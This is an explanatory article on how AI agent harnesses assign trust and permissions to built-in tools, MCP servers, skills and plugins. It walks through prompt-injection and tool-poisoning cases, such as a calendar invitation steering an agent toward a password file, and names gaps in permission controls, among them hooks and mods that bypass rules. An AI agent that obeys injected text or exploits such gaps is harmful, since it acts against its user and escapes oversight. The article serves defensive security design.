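# Trust levels for tools, plugins and skills in AI agent harnesses

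## What an agent harness loads, and whose authority it uses

An agent harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around a language model that lets the model act on a computer. The model by itself only takes in and produces text. The harness gathers the text that the model reads, carries out the actions that the model requests, and determines which requests to refuse. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. The phrase "harness engineering" came into circulation only in February 2026. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are both harnesses, and Anthropic describes Claude Code as a harness around Claude.

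Users can add to an agent harness after installing it, for example by connecting a calendar or a database, or by installing a folder of instructions that somebody else wrote. Each addition needs some access to be useful, and the harness has to determine how much it gets.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an engineer who works on Codex, describes how the harness builds a prompt when a user types a request. The prompt contains a system message, a definition of every available tool, standing instructions, a description of what the agent may do without asking, any instruction files the user keeps, and a note of the current folder, followed by the user's request. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user, and assistant.

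The model then either writes an answer for the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call. The request is text that names a tool and its arguments, such as the shell and a command that prints a file. It has no effect on the computer until the harness acts on it. The harness runs the command if its rules permit, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools, and a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

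The harness appends new text to the prompt rather than replacing it, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A sentence from the third tool result is still in the prompt when the ninetieth arrives, unless the harness has since compressed the conversation into a summary.

A harness can limit the calls it runs with a sandbox and with permissions, and either can fail while the other still works. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes the two. A sandbox is enforced outside the model and limits which files, processes and network addresses code can reach. Permissions determine which actions within those limits can run without asking the user.

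### Tools, servers, skills and plugins

A first-party tool, such as the shell or the file editor, is one that the maker of the harness built and shipped with it. Anything added later is an extension.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The harness acts as the host, which means it opens one client connection to each server, requests a list of the server's tools, and forwards the model's tool calls to that server. A server can be a remote service or a program that the harness starts on the user's machine.

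A skill is a folder of written instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires the folder to contain a file with a name, a description and the instructions, and allows it to include scripts. The agent loads the skill in stages. At startup, the model gets only the name and description, about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It gets the full instructions, ideally under 5,000 tokens, after it selects the skill for a task, and scripts or reference files only if the task requires them.

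A plugin is an installable package of such parts. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a common format, published in August with Microsoft, OpenAI and others. The format puts skills and MCP servers into one package for any compatible agent. Claude Code's plugins can also include hooks, which are handlers that run automatically at fixed moments, such as the start of a session. Someone who installs a plugin for its instructions may therefore be installing programs as well.

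### Code that runs and text that the model reads

Each of these extensions can affect the computer by running as code or by supplying text that the model reads and acts on.

Running code is the familiar route. A local MCP server is an ordinary process, and Red Hat points out that a skill's scripts run with the agent's permissions, which are often the user's own. A sandbox may not contain this code. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covered only the shell tool that Codex itself supplied. Tools from MCP servers ran outside it and had to provide their own guardrails.

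Text can influence an agent without running as a process. A skill that is just a page of instructions contains nothing for a malware scanner to find, yet the agent may use its shell access to follow them. Text can also take effect earlier than code. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) showed that a server's tool descriptions enter the model's context when the harness connects, so the server can influence the model before any of its tools are called. An attack that uses those descriptions is called tool poisoning. Some harnesses have since reduced this exposure. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code now loads full tool definitions only when the model needs them. But the tool names and the server's general instructions, which the server's author also writes, still load at the start.

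Once the text is in the prompt, its origin is hard to see. In Bolin's example tool list, a third-party weather tool has the same format as the built-in shell, and only a prefix on its name shows where it came from. Claude Code sends some models its list of available skills in a message with the user's role, so a third party's description of its own skill can reach the model under the same label as the user's request.

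In the Model Context Protocol architecture, a server should not read the whole conversation or see into another server, and only the host combines everything. This protects one server's data from being read directly by another. It gives less protection against one server's text influencing how another server's tools are used, because the host puts the two together. The Model Context Protocol specification treats tools as arbitrary code execution, and their descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also states that the protocol cannot enforce any of this, so the harness has to decide which servers to trust, and with what.

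*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, concludes that a compromised tool is both a malicious-code threat and a route for prompt injection. A review that covers only one of these risks is incomplete.

### Authority that comes from the account

Most computers grant rights by user account. When a program tries to open a file by name, the operating system checks who is running the program, but not whether anyone meant it to have that particular file. Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for rights that a program can use merely because of who is running it. If the same person starts a text editor and a calculator, both can normally open the same files, although the calculator needs none of them.

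*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of how this goes wrong. Hardy called it a nearly true story. Customers of Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

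The code was correct until someone added the licence. Hardy found problems with the obvious fixes. Barring debugging output from the system directory might block legitimate uses. If the compiler refused the billing file by name, other sensitive files would still be unprotected, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy concluded that the compiler held both the customer's authority and its own, with no way to specify which applied to a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that both name a resource and carry the right to use it.

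The older principle of least privilege would have limited the damage. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that a program should run with the smallest set of rights its job requires. The compiler needed write access to only one statistics file for its own job, but it had write access to the whole directory.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent because the job is not fixed in advance. Asked to fix some failing tests, Claude Code may run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the results of the last one, so nobody could have listed the exact files beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum discusses granting rights for one task and revoking them straight afterwards, but notes that much of an agent's value lies in recurring jobs, such as updating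 a calendar from an inbox every day. In practice, people often grant too much access. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes users of the GitHub server giving its tools blanket access to act for them. That access could cover both private and public code repositories, which allowed malicious or compromised tools to copy private material into public view.

### How text confuses the deputy

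Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the user's input so that the database never interprets it as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to mark data, because both instructions and data are sequences of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them.

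The ranked roles in a Codex prompt indicate how much weight the model should give each message, but the model can still get this wrong, so the roles do not supply the missing boundary. David C concludes that a complete fix may never come, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof, and he lists training and marking techniques that make attacks harder. Attacks will still sometimes get through, so a harness needs at least some limits outside the model, where nothing in the prompt can override them.

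The confused deputy problem takes two forms in agents, and a fix for one can miss the other. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem using a set R of permitted pairs, where (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to see everyone's salaries asks the company's agent for them, and the agent, which does have access, hands them over. The fix is for the agent to act with the employee's permissions. Red Hat likewise recommends that an agent never have more rights than the person running it.

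Limiting an agent to its user's rights changes nothing on a developer's own laptop, where the developer, and so the agent, is entitled to every file in the account. Whoever wrote the web page or email that the agent is reading has no such rights. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes how an agent holding a user's authority exercises it for someone else because of content it was asked to read. Red Hat also suggests giving the agent only a subset of the user's rights, derived from the task. That would help here, though Red Hat presents it as an area still to explore.

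An agent running under a user's account has all four problems. Its shell can run any command the user could run, which is ambient authority. The account can do far more than a single task needs, which violates least privilege before the work starts. Like the compiler that served two masters, the agent works for the user while reading text from many other people. Prompt injection lets any of those people try to direct the agent without finding a bug in the code.

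### One agent and three components

For example, a developer runs an agent with a built-in shell and file editor on a laptop, under an ordinary account. The developer has connected a calendar server from an outside company and has written a skill for drafting release notes, the summary of changes released with each new version of a program.

| Component | Author | What runs | What the model reads |
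|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and file editor | Maker of the harness | Any command or edit, with the rights of the developer's account | Tool definitions, command output, file contents |
| Calendar server | Outside company | A separate program with access to the developer's calendar | Tool descriptions, plus event titles and notes, some from strangers who sent invitations |
| Release-notes skill | The developer | Nothing of its own; it relies on the shell and editor | The developer's instructions, then descriptions of code changes by other contributors |

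The developer asks the agent to draft notes for the new version and put the release date on the calendar. The agent needs to read the project's history, write one file, check the calendar and create one event. None of this requires the developer's saved passwords. While checking for a free date, the agent reads an invitation from a stranger, and the model treats part of the invitation as an instruction to open the password file.

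Every component has worked as its author intended. The calendar server returned a real event, the skill contains nothing deceptive, and the tool about to open the file came with the harness. Which safeguard should have stopped the tool depends on whether privileges should follow the author, the task, the action or the session.

If permissions depend on who wrote the tool, the calendar server gets few and the shell gets many, so the agent can still use the shell to open the password file. If they depend on the task, the file is out of reach because nobody granted access to it or a sandbox excludes it, but someone must first work out what access the release notes require. If they depend on the action, a person or a program must examine the request to open the file and recognise that it does not belong. If they depend on the session, the agent loses permissions once it has read the stranger's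 text. David C relays a blunt version of this rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. The stranger has no right to run commands on the laptop, so the password file would be safe, but the agent would also be unable to write the release notes.

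## How current harnesses treat built-in tools, plugins and skills

As of late 2026, new Claude Code sessions in the terminal or in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, start in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second model called the permission classifier reviews actions that users previously approved by hand. Manual mode keeps the older arrangement, asking the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic, auto mode has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283, except in organisations that use its HIPAA configuration for health data. Scripted runs also start in Manual mode. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless someone has approved it in advance.

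### What Claude Code runs without asking

The classifier reviews only some of what the agent does. Claude Code first checks an action against rules that the user, the project or the organisation has written. These rules allow a kind of call, deny it or require a prompt. If no rule applies, read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder generally go ahead immediately. Most other actions go to the classifier. The table shows how this order, as Anthropic describes it, applies to each kind of component.

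| Component | Runs without a question | Goes to the classifier | Goes to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tools | Most reads, and edits in the working folder | Edits to protected locations, such as Claude Code's own settings folder | The first read outside the working folder |
| Built-in shell | Most commands that only read, and commands that a narrow rule allows | Most other commands | Commands that match an "ask" rule |
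| MCP server | Calls that a rule allows | Most other calls | Tools whose server requires a person's answer, and connectors that the organisation has set to "ask" |
| Skill | Its name and description enter the prompt | Shell commands and edits that follow from it, as above | The same questions as for the shell and file tools |
| Plugin hook | The hook's own program, at its set moment | Nothing, since a hook is not a tool call | The decision to install the plugin |

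In the release-notes example, the agent could read the project's history and write the notes without anyone's approval. The new calendar event would normally go to the classifier. The password file is outside the working folder, and Claude Code asks the developer the first time a file tool reaches outside that folder. One of the four answers allows all such reads from then on, so a developer who once chose it to let the agent look at a neighbouring project wouldn't be asked when the agent later opened the password file. If the file were inside the working folder, Claude Code wouldn't ask even the first time, unless somebody had written a rule against reading it. The classifier might still stop the agent from sending the contents away, because its default block list includes sending sensitive data to outside addresses.

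Auto mode also suspends allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that permits every shell command, because those commands would otherwise skip the classifier. A rule that permits one exact test command still applies.

Third-party tools get somewhat stricter treatment than built-in ones. Claude Code has a fixed list of shell commands that it recognises as read-only, but it presumably has much less information about what a third-party tool does. It ignores an allow rule for MCP tools unless the rule names a particular server, while a deny rule can cover every tool from every server. A server's author can also mark a tool as needing the user's response, and Claude Code then asks the user even if a rule allows the call.

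### Installation as consent

Red Hat describes the same product more harshly, saying that installing a Claude Code plugin means trusting the developer, and the developer's entire release process, with the same access as the user. A skill in the plugin can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, although the user agreed only to the installation. Pluto Security, a security company, similarly says that a single click activates skills, servers, hooks and other programs together.

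On this view, installing a plugin signals trust in it. This is accurate for part of what a plugin does. A session-start hook runs with the user's full rights before the user has typed anything, and no classifier reviews it. The descriptions of the plugin's skills also enter the prompt without further approval. But the model's tool calls must still pass the rules and the classifier after installation.

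This second check does little against a plugin whose author is hostile, since a hook can read the password file without asking the model. It helps more when the plugin is harmless but the agent has read a calendar invitation containing malicious instructions. Checks on tool calls therefore mainly protect against agents that have been misled, and users have to guard against malicious code when they decide whether to install a plugin.

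Some add-ons can also affect which calls Claude Code approves. A plugin's hook can run before a tool call and block it, force a prompt or skip one that would otherwise appear. Anthropic says that the hook cannot override a deny or ask rule. Mods, another kind of Claude Code add-on, are an exception. By default, a mod cannot override deny rules if the machine has managed settings from an organisation or the user has signed in with a Team or Enterprise account. Without either, a mod can approve a call that an individual developer's deny rule forbids.

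Before installing a plugin in Claude Code, the user can open a panel that, according to Anthropic, can list the commands, skills, hooks and servers the plugin will add. For a plugin from a local or custom marketplace, the panel may show only a notice that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. Users may therefore see the fewest details about some plugins whose origin is least familiar to them. Claude Code also installs any plugins that the chosen one depends on and lists them in the message confirming the installation.

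By default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and from marketplaces the user has added through a claude.ai account, but not from the community marketplace or third parties. An official plugin can therefore change between sessions without a new decision by the user, while a third-party plugin stays at the installed version, including any security flaws, until the user updates it. Red Hat points out that the operator of a remote MCP server can change what the server returns without changing the plugin, so neither setting keeps the server's behaviour constant.

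### Which settings prevail

Claude Code reads settings from five levels. Anthropic ranks them as follows, from highest to lowest:

1. Managed settings, which an organisation deploys.
2. Settings given on the command line for one session.
3. Project local settings, which are one person's settings for one project.
4. Shared project settings, which a team keeps with its code.
5. User settings, which apply to all of one person's projects.

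When a setting has a single value, the value from the highest level that sets it usually applies. If a team's shared file sets one model and a developer's user file sets another, the harness uses the team's model in that project. The developer can override this with a project-local setting unless the organisation has fixed the value.

Permission rules work differently because they are lists, and Claude Code merges the lists from all five levels. It then checks all the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. More specific rules get no priority, so someone who denies all commands for a cloud service cannot make an exception for the command that lists stored files.

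A prohibition at any level therefore applies at every other level, apart from the exception for mods. A permission at any level also takes effect unless another rule overrides it. If an organisation only lists what it allows, its developers can still add permissions of their own. To limit them, it has to write deny rules or turn on a managed setting that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from everywhere else.

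The shared project file is a particular risk because it arrives with the code, possibly from a stranger, and takes precedence over the user's own file. Claude Code applies the shared file's deny and ask rules immediately, but holds its allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them. It also ignores any instruction in that file to start the session in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission prompts. According to Red Hat, Anthropic treats the dialog as the security boundary, so once the user has trusted a folder, the instructions inside it count as trusted too.

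Anthropic says that Claude Code itself enforces these rules, so no text in a prompt or instruction file can change them. In auto mode, a user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will treat it as a reason to block the action. This is less dependable than a rule because the limit can be lost if the harness compresses a long conversation and drops the message.

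Rules for shell commands match the text of a command, so a rule against a program may miss the same program started in another way. For a firm limit on files and network addresses, Anthropic recommends the sandbox, which covers shell commands and the processes they start. As with the Codex sandbox that Bolin described, a third party's local server can end up less confined than the harness maker's own shell, which is odd if less trusted tools are supposed to be more confined.

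Businesses that use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, can control which plugins their developers use through a managed settings file. According to GitHub, the file can install or block particular plugins, add marketplaces, or restrict installation to marketplaces that the business manages. It applies in VS Code as well as in Copilot's own clients. The business sets a baseline, and approved settings for particular teams add to it. Because a plugin can include the configuration for an MCP server, GitHub recommends also using a separate list that approves or blocks servers by address, command or name.

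### What Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves to each client

The designers of the common plugin format that GitHub, OpenAI and others published on 6 August 2026 chose not to use it to settle these differences. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026), written by one of the specification's core maintainers, describes a package format with a deliberately narrow scope. A plugin is a folder that contains a short file called a manifest, with skills in one fixed place and the configuration for MCP servers in another. The specification defines how to validate the package and how to handle partial failures. If one server won't start, for example, the client reports the failure and loads the rest.

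The smallest valid manifest contains only the specification version and the plugin's name, so a package can meet the standard without identifying its author or listing the access it needs.

The client, meaning the harness that loads the plugin, decides whether and how to enforce such a list. Kirschner assigns permissions, approval prompts and sandboxing to clients, and also leaves publisher identity, provenance, signatures, marketplaces, installation and updates outside the format. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, explain Google's decision to join the project and defend these omissions. They argue that a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users, so a single approval system would not suit them all.

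In The Next Web's *OpenAI and four rivals just agreed on one standard for AI agents*, Dax Raad, a developer of programming tools, calls the standard "thin" and predicts that the useful parts will end up in extensions for particular clients. He was concerned about portability, but those extensions also matter for security. Kirschner says that version 1.0 leaves out hooks because clients have not agreed on how hooks should behave or on a security model for them. Each client can instead have its own folder in the package, which other clients ignore.

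Copilot loads hooks from its folder in the package, so the same package could supply only instructions in one client and start programs in Copilot. Testing it in the other client would reveal little about what it does in Copilot. The fixed layout does help someone who reads the package before installing it, because the manifest cannot move skills or servers to unexpected places and the folders for particular clients are easy to see.

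The same instructions can also fall under several permission systems. Hou and colleagues describe a Google package of skills for building agents, which developers can use in Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent), Claude Code and Cursor. Kirschner's list of clients that support the new format includes VS Code, GitHub Copilot, Codex and Cursor. The format does not transfer a user's decision to trust a plugin, or the limits the user set, from one client to another.

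### What marketplaces check

Sources disagree about whether Claude Code's plugins are vetted and pinned to fixed versions. Red Hat says that the ecosystem has no central vetting, code signing or version pinning. The consultancy Rubinlake says in *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* that Anthropic curates the official marketplace and automatically screens plugins for the community one, whose catalogue pins each plugin to an exact version of its code.

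Part of the disagreement probably comes from the word "marketplace". In Claude Code, it can mean any catalogue the user adds, including a stranger's code repository or a folder on the same computer. Red Hat's description fits these well, but it is too broad for the community catalogue if Rubinlake is right. A user who knows only that a plugin came from "a marketplace" knows little about who has examined it.

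Anthropic also runs a malware scanner, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* says Claude examines a third-party skill or plugin when someone in the organisation uploads or edits it. Most scans take one or two minutes. A pass lets the installation continue, a warning requires the user to acknowledge a caution, and a fail blocks the item. An owner, or a member with the right permission, can override a block where that option is available. The override applies only to that version, and Claude scans the next one.

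The scanner is on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. It does not examine MCP servers, skills that arrive through them, or anything that was in the organisation before scanning began. It is not available to organisations with certain privacy arrangements, including the HIPAA configuration and zero data retention. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that skills uploaded through the Claude API, which developers use to build their own products, are not scanned either. A pass means only that the scan found no sign of malicious intent, so a badly written skill that deletes the wrong files could still pass.

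In the shared skill library that Anthropic describes, an organisation can require a person to approve a skill before it becomes available to others. Updates go through the same review, and existing users stay on the approved version until it is finished. Reviewing updates covers later changes to a harmless skill, which a single check at installation would miss.

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) criticises Anthropic for opening its marketplace to Team plans, which start at two people, while reserving the scanner for Enterprise plans, which require at least 20 seats. A company of ten would have to pay for twice as many seats as it has staff to get the scanner. Anthropic advises customers without it to use skills from trusted sources and audit any others thoroughly. But according to Novaknown, administrators on Team plans cannot see the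 files in skills that employees create, so the person responsible for the audit may be unable to do it. The strongest control these administrators have is to turn off skill creation for everyone.

Novaknown contrasts this with Microsoft's marketplace for VS Code extensions, which scans and signs every extension and removes malicious ones from users' machines at no charge. A large store can therefore offer these protections to everyone, but Copilot's agent plugins may not receive them, because they come from a different catalogue. VS Code and Copilot include a marketplace called Awesome Copilot by default, and GitHub's announcement of the plugin format describes no security check for it.

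DeepSeek Harness, an open-source agent harness from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had about 35,000 third-party plugins by early November but no official marketplace, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). About 60% of active users had created or installed at least one plugin. DeepSeek plans to open an official marketplace and improve plugin security, but the article gives no vetting rules.

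For now, the "Community plugins" link on DeepSeek's product page leads to a GitHub topic, a label that repository owners apply themselves. 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026), a Chinese guide to popular plugins, also describes an experimental feature that lets users add third-party indexes and install plugins from them.

DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* tells users to install plugins, MCP servers, skills and hooks only if they come from trusted sources and have been reviewed. The same rule applies to their dependencies, the other software they need to run. The policy does not say who should do the review, so without an official store it falls largely to the person installing the plugin. Few users are likely to read all that code. The policy's first recommendation is to run the harness in a virtual machine or container with limited privileges, which does not depend on anyone having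 read the code.

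## The case for ranking extensions by publisher and review

Few DeepSeek users are likely to review the plugins they install, but someone else could do it for them. The harness could then sort extensions into trust tiers by who published them and how closely anyone has checked them, and give every extension in a tier the same default privileges.

### Review done once for many users

According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), community marketplaces hold hundreds of thousands of skills, and the major ones require no security review. If a careful reading of one skill takes two hours and a thousand people install it, checking it individually would take them two thousand hours in total. Nearly all of them would skip that reading, so one shared review would give them a check they would otherwise not have had.

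A shared reviewer can also run tests that few users would set up for themselves. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes how the company checks the skills it publishes. A scanner looks for risky behaviour and can reject a skill, and a second check compares the skill with those already in the catalogue. Agents then attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox, with and without the skill, and the difference in scores measures the skill's effect. The author also completes a skill card that names the owner and describes the known risks, and the skill is signed as the final step.

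NVIDIA includes the live test because a skill can pass every security check and still make an agent worse. *SoK* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of research on skills, cites a benchmark of 86 tasks in which curated skills raised agents' success rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. These results suggest that curation is worth the effort, though they measure usefulness rather than safety.

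Reviewers can also look at a skill as a whole. NVIDIA's scanner compares a skill's stated purpose with the access it requests and the files it includes, so it can flag a skill that describes one task while its scripts enable another. Checking commands one at a time may miss this mismatch if each command looks harmless by itself.

Perhaps the best argument is that review saves the user's attention. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that people who must approve every irreversible action end up approving all of them without looking. If reviewers have already examined most of an agent's skills, the harness can reserve approval prompts for the rest.

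A known publisher also has something to lose. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, anyone who publishes in the official server registry must first prove control of a GitHub account or web domain, which then forms part of the server's name. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under that organisation's name. ClawHub, a marketplace for skills and plugins, can place a publisher or listing on hold after a severe finding.

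It is unclear how much accountability deters anyone. Jiang and colleagues found that platforms rarely make clear who is responsible when a third-party skill causes harm, and an author loses little by losing a throwaway account. Accountability is therefore a better reason to trust an established company than to trust every registered publisher.

### Four tiers for skills

Jiang and colleagues propose four tiers:

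- **Tier 1, metadata only.** The agent sees the skill's name and description, so it can find the skill without loading any instructions or code.
- **Tier 2, instruction access.** The skill's written instructions enter the prompt.
- **Tier 3, supervised execution.** The skill can call tools and run code, but the user approves each action or the skill runs in a restricted sandbox.
- **Tier 4, autonomous execution.** The skill acts without approval for each step, under monitoring and within limits that somebody set in advance.

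Untrusted skills start in Tier 1 and move up only by an explicit decision, backed by a check of their provenance. A skill that has behaved reliably over several uses in Tier 3 may move to Tier 4, while a single safety violation should move it down. The harness has to control these changes itself, because a skill's description could contain text meant to trick the agent into loading the skill at a higher tier.

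The proposal does not specify how many good uses are enough, or how far a violation drops a skill. A clean record is also weak evidence that an author is not hostile, since a hostile author can behave well until the skill is promoted, and the skill is then demoted only after it has done harm.

Jiang and colleagues themselves warn that Tier 2 separates reading from acting only if the harness enforces a read-only mode while it loads the instructions and requires separate approval for tool use. Otherwise the model reads the instructions and calls tools as usual, and the skill has in effect reached Tier 3.

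The slide may continue past Tier 3. That tier includes approval or a sandbox, but if the harness lets its own shell run without either, a text-only skill can use that shell freely. Claude Code applies the same rules to commands that follow from a skill as to any other commands. In practice, a harness like this can only list a skill or load it, and a loaded skill gets the privileges of the surrounding tools.

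### Asking a person only about unverified skills

Metere's proposal records the result of a review in the skill's manifest, which also contains the signer, the version, a sensitivity label and a list of capabilities. Here, "capability" means an entry in this list, such as permission to write under one folder, not Hardy's unforgeable reference. The Agent Plugins 1.0 manifest has no standard field for a verification level, so a harness that loads those plugins would have to record it elsewhere.

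When a session starts, the harness looks up the signer in a locked list of trusted keys, checks the signature, and confirms that the signer is authorized to vouch for the stated trust level. Nobody can raise a level during the session. If the agent tries to edit a loaded skill, the harness treats the edit as irreversible, and an approved edit produces a new skill that needs verification before the next session.

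The capability gate is the layer between the model and its tools. It treats a call as reversible if the harness can restore the earlier state by itself, for example by discarding a file change that it has held in memory. Sending an email is irreversible. The verification level determines what happens to irreversible calls:

| Level | Basis | Irreversible calls on the skill's list | Irreversible calls not on the list |
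|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | No examination that the harness recognises | Need approval | Need approval |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list | Go ahead, with a log entry | Need approval |
| Tested | The skill has also passed an adversarial test | Go ahead, with a running check that can end the session | Need approval |
| Formal | A tool has proved that the skill stays within its list | Same as for tested skills | Need approval |

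Approval can come from a person or from a written policy that the model cannot reach. Metere is inconsistent about the last column. In the description of the manifest, the gate denies any capability not on the list, but the gate's rules allow such a call to go to a person for approval.

Most of the questions disappear at the declared level, where one signer's professional judgement is enough. Metere called the formal level aspirational.

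Metere chose fixed levels over a numerical score because an agent might argue its way to a higher score, and because people can audit and revoke a discrete decision. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its trust score can decay, and cut-offs at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 divide skills into four levels, from unsigned to formally verified.

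### What the adversarial test measures

To award the tested level, a tester records the state of a set of files, runs the agent and lists every change. Call this list D. The harness's log supplies a second list, S, of the irreversible actions that it approved and completed. If p keeps only the operation and the target of each entry, the run passes when

p(D) = p(S)

with repeated entries counted separately. Metere calls this the biconditional criterion, because every change needs a matching log entry and every log entry needs a matching change. If the log contains one overwrite of the release notes, but a second file has also disappeared, the run fails.

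A mismatch can expose an action that bypassed the gate, a log entry for something that never happened, an approved action that silently failed, or an action that hit the wrong target. According to Metere, the criterion does not detect harmful content written to an approved file, or data that the agent reads and leaks. Changes that somebody else makes to the same files can also make its results unreliable.

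In Metere's first experiment, two to eight agents with roles such as "cleaner" and "consolidator" tried to delete or alter up to 200 office-style files. Over 27,000 runs, the criterion caught every fault that Metere had inserted and raised no false alarms. The inserted faults were the same four kinds that the criterion is defined to detect, so the result mainly confirms that the software implements the definition.

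The second experiment used models from ten families to generate 9,724 requests, about half of them hostile. An open-source harness from Enclawed, Metere's company, blocked 76.3% of the hostile requests and none of the legitimate ones. A version with an added behavioural monitor blocked 80.2% of the hostile requests and 0.6% of the legitimate ones. Metere attributes the misses to output from the attacking models that wasn't harmful, such as refusals and malformed text. Neither experiment tested whether skills with a higher verification level did less damage than unverified ones.

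Meeting the criterion also reveals little about the skill itself. In the first experiment the gate approved every irreversible request, so the agents could have deleted the whole folder and still passed, as long as the log recorded each deletion. A pass shows that the log matches the changes to the files. Users still rely on the signer who examined the skill for assurance that it keeps to its list and that the list is reasonable. Metere describes the criterion as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

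### Keeping the reviewed version in use

A review is useful only if the harness runs the version the reviewer saw. Signing, pinning and registries are meant to ensure this, and all three rely on hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash.

A publisher signs a skill by using a private key to produce a signature over the skill's contents. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a signature that covers the whole folder, including scripts and reference files. Strict verification fails if someone has changed or added a file. NVIDIA recommends strict verification, but the sample commands in its verified-skills announcement include an option to ignore unsigned files, which would let an added script through. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and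 colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid signature proves who published the files but not what they do.

In April, GitHub (2026) added a skill installer to its command-line program. The installer can pin a skill to a release label, such as v1.2.0, or to the hash of one snapshot of the code. The hash is safer unless the publisher has made releases immutable, since someone who took over the repository might otherwise change what the label refers to. The installer skips pinned skills when it updates the others. GitHub does not verify the skills, so a pinned skill can still be malicious.

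Teams can do the same for a whole project with a lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. In Microsoft's *OpenAPM v0.1*, a working draft of a package format for agents, the installer checks a registry archive against its hash before unpacking it. A "frozen" install fails if the lockfile lacks a pin. The draft forbids registries from replacing the contents of a published version, so even a small fix needs a new version number. It leaves publisher identity and signatures to version 0.2.

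A registry links names to publishers and versions. The official MCP Registry stores metadata about servers, and publishers cannot change a version's metadata after releasing it. The registry removes malware and spam, but under the MCP Registry policy, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A verified name there is evidence of who published a server, but not of any review.

Remote servers are harder to pin to a reviewed version. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, the protocol gives clients no built-in way to check that an approved tool is unchanged. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that providers sign each tool's definition, including its description, inputs and permissions. The client would store a hash of the definition when the user approves the tool, and ask again if the definition changes.

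Their example is a wallpaper tool that starts uploading financial documents after the user has approved it. A signed definition would reveal the change if the provider altered the tool's description, its permissions or the formal contract for its inputs and outputs. But if the provider changed only the program on its own server, the hash would stay the same.

### When a review goes out of date

The main objection to ranking by review is that a review covers an extension only as it was when reviewed. In the lifecycle described in *Agent Skill Security* (2026), an updated skill inherits the trust its earlier versions gained. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) treats safety as a property of the whole lifecycle, because the weak point may be publication, installation or a later combination with other skills. A skill can also become unsafe without changing. Jiang and colleagues give the example of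 a skill that visits a web page that an attacker later alters.

Supporters of review can reply that pinning, repeated review and revocation deal with most of this. Pinning prevents unseen changes. In Metere's scheme, the tested level applies to one exact hash, so any edit cancels it. The harness also rejects an older signed manifest once it has seen a newer one, which makes it harder to restore a version with a known flaw. Revocation covers mistakes the reviewer missed, and *Dynamic Agent Skills* lists takedown, remediation and control of ownership among a marketplace's needs.

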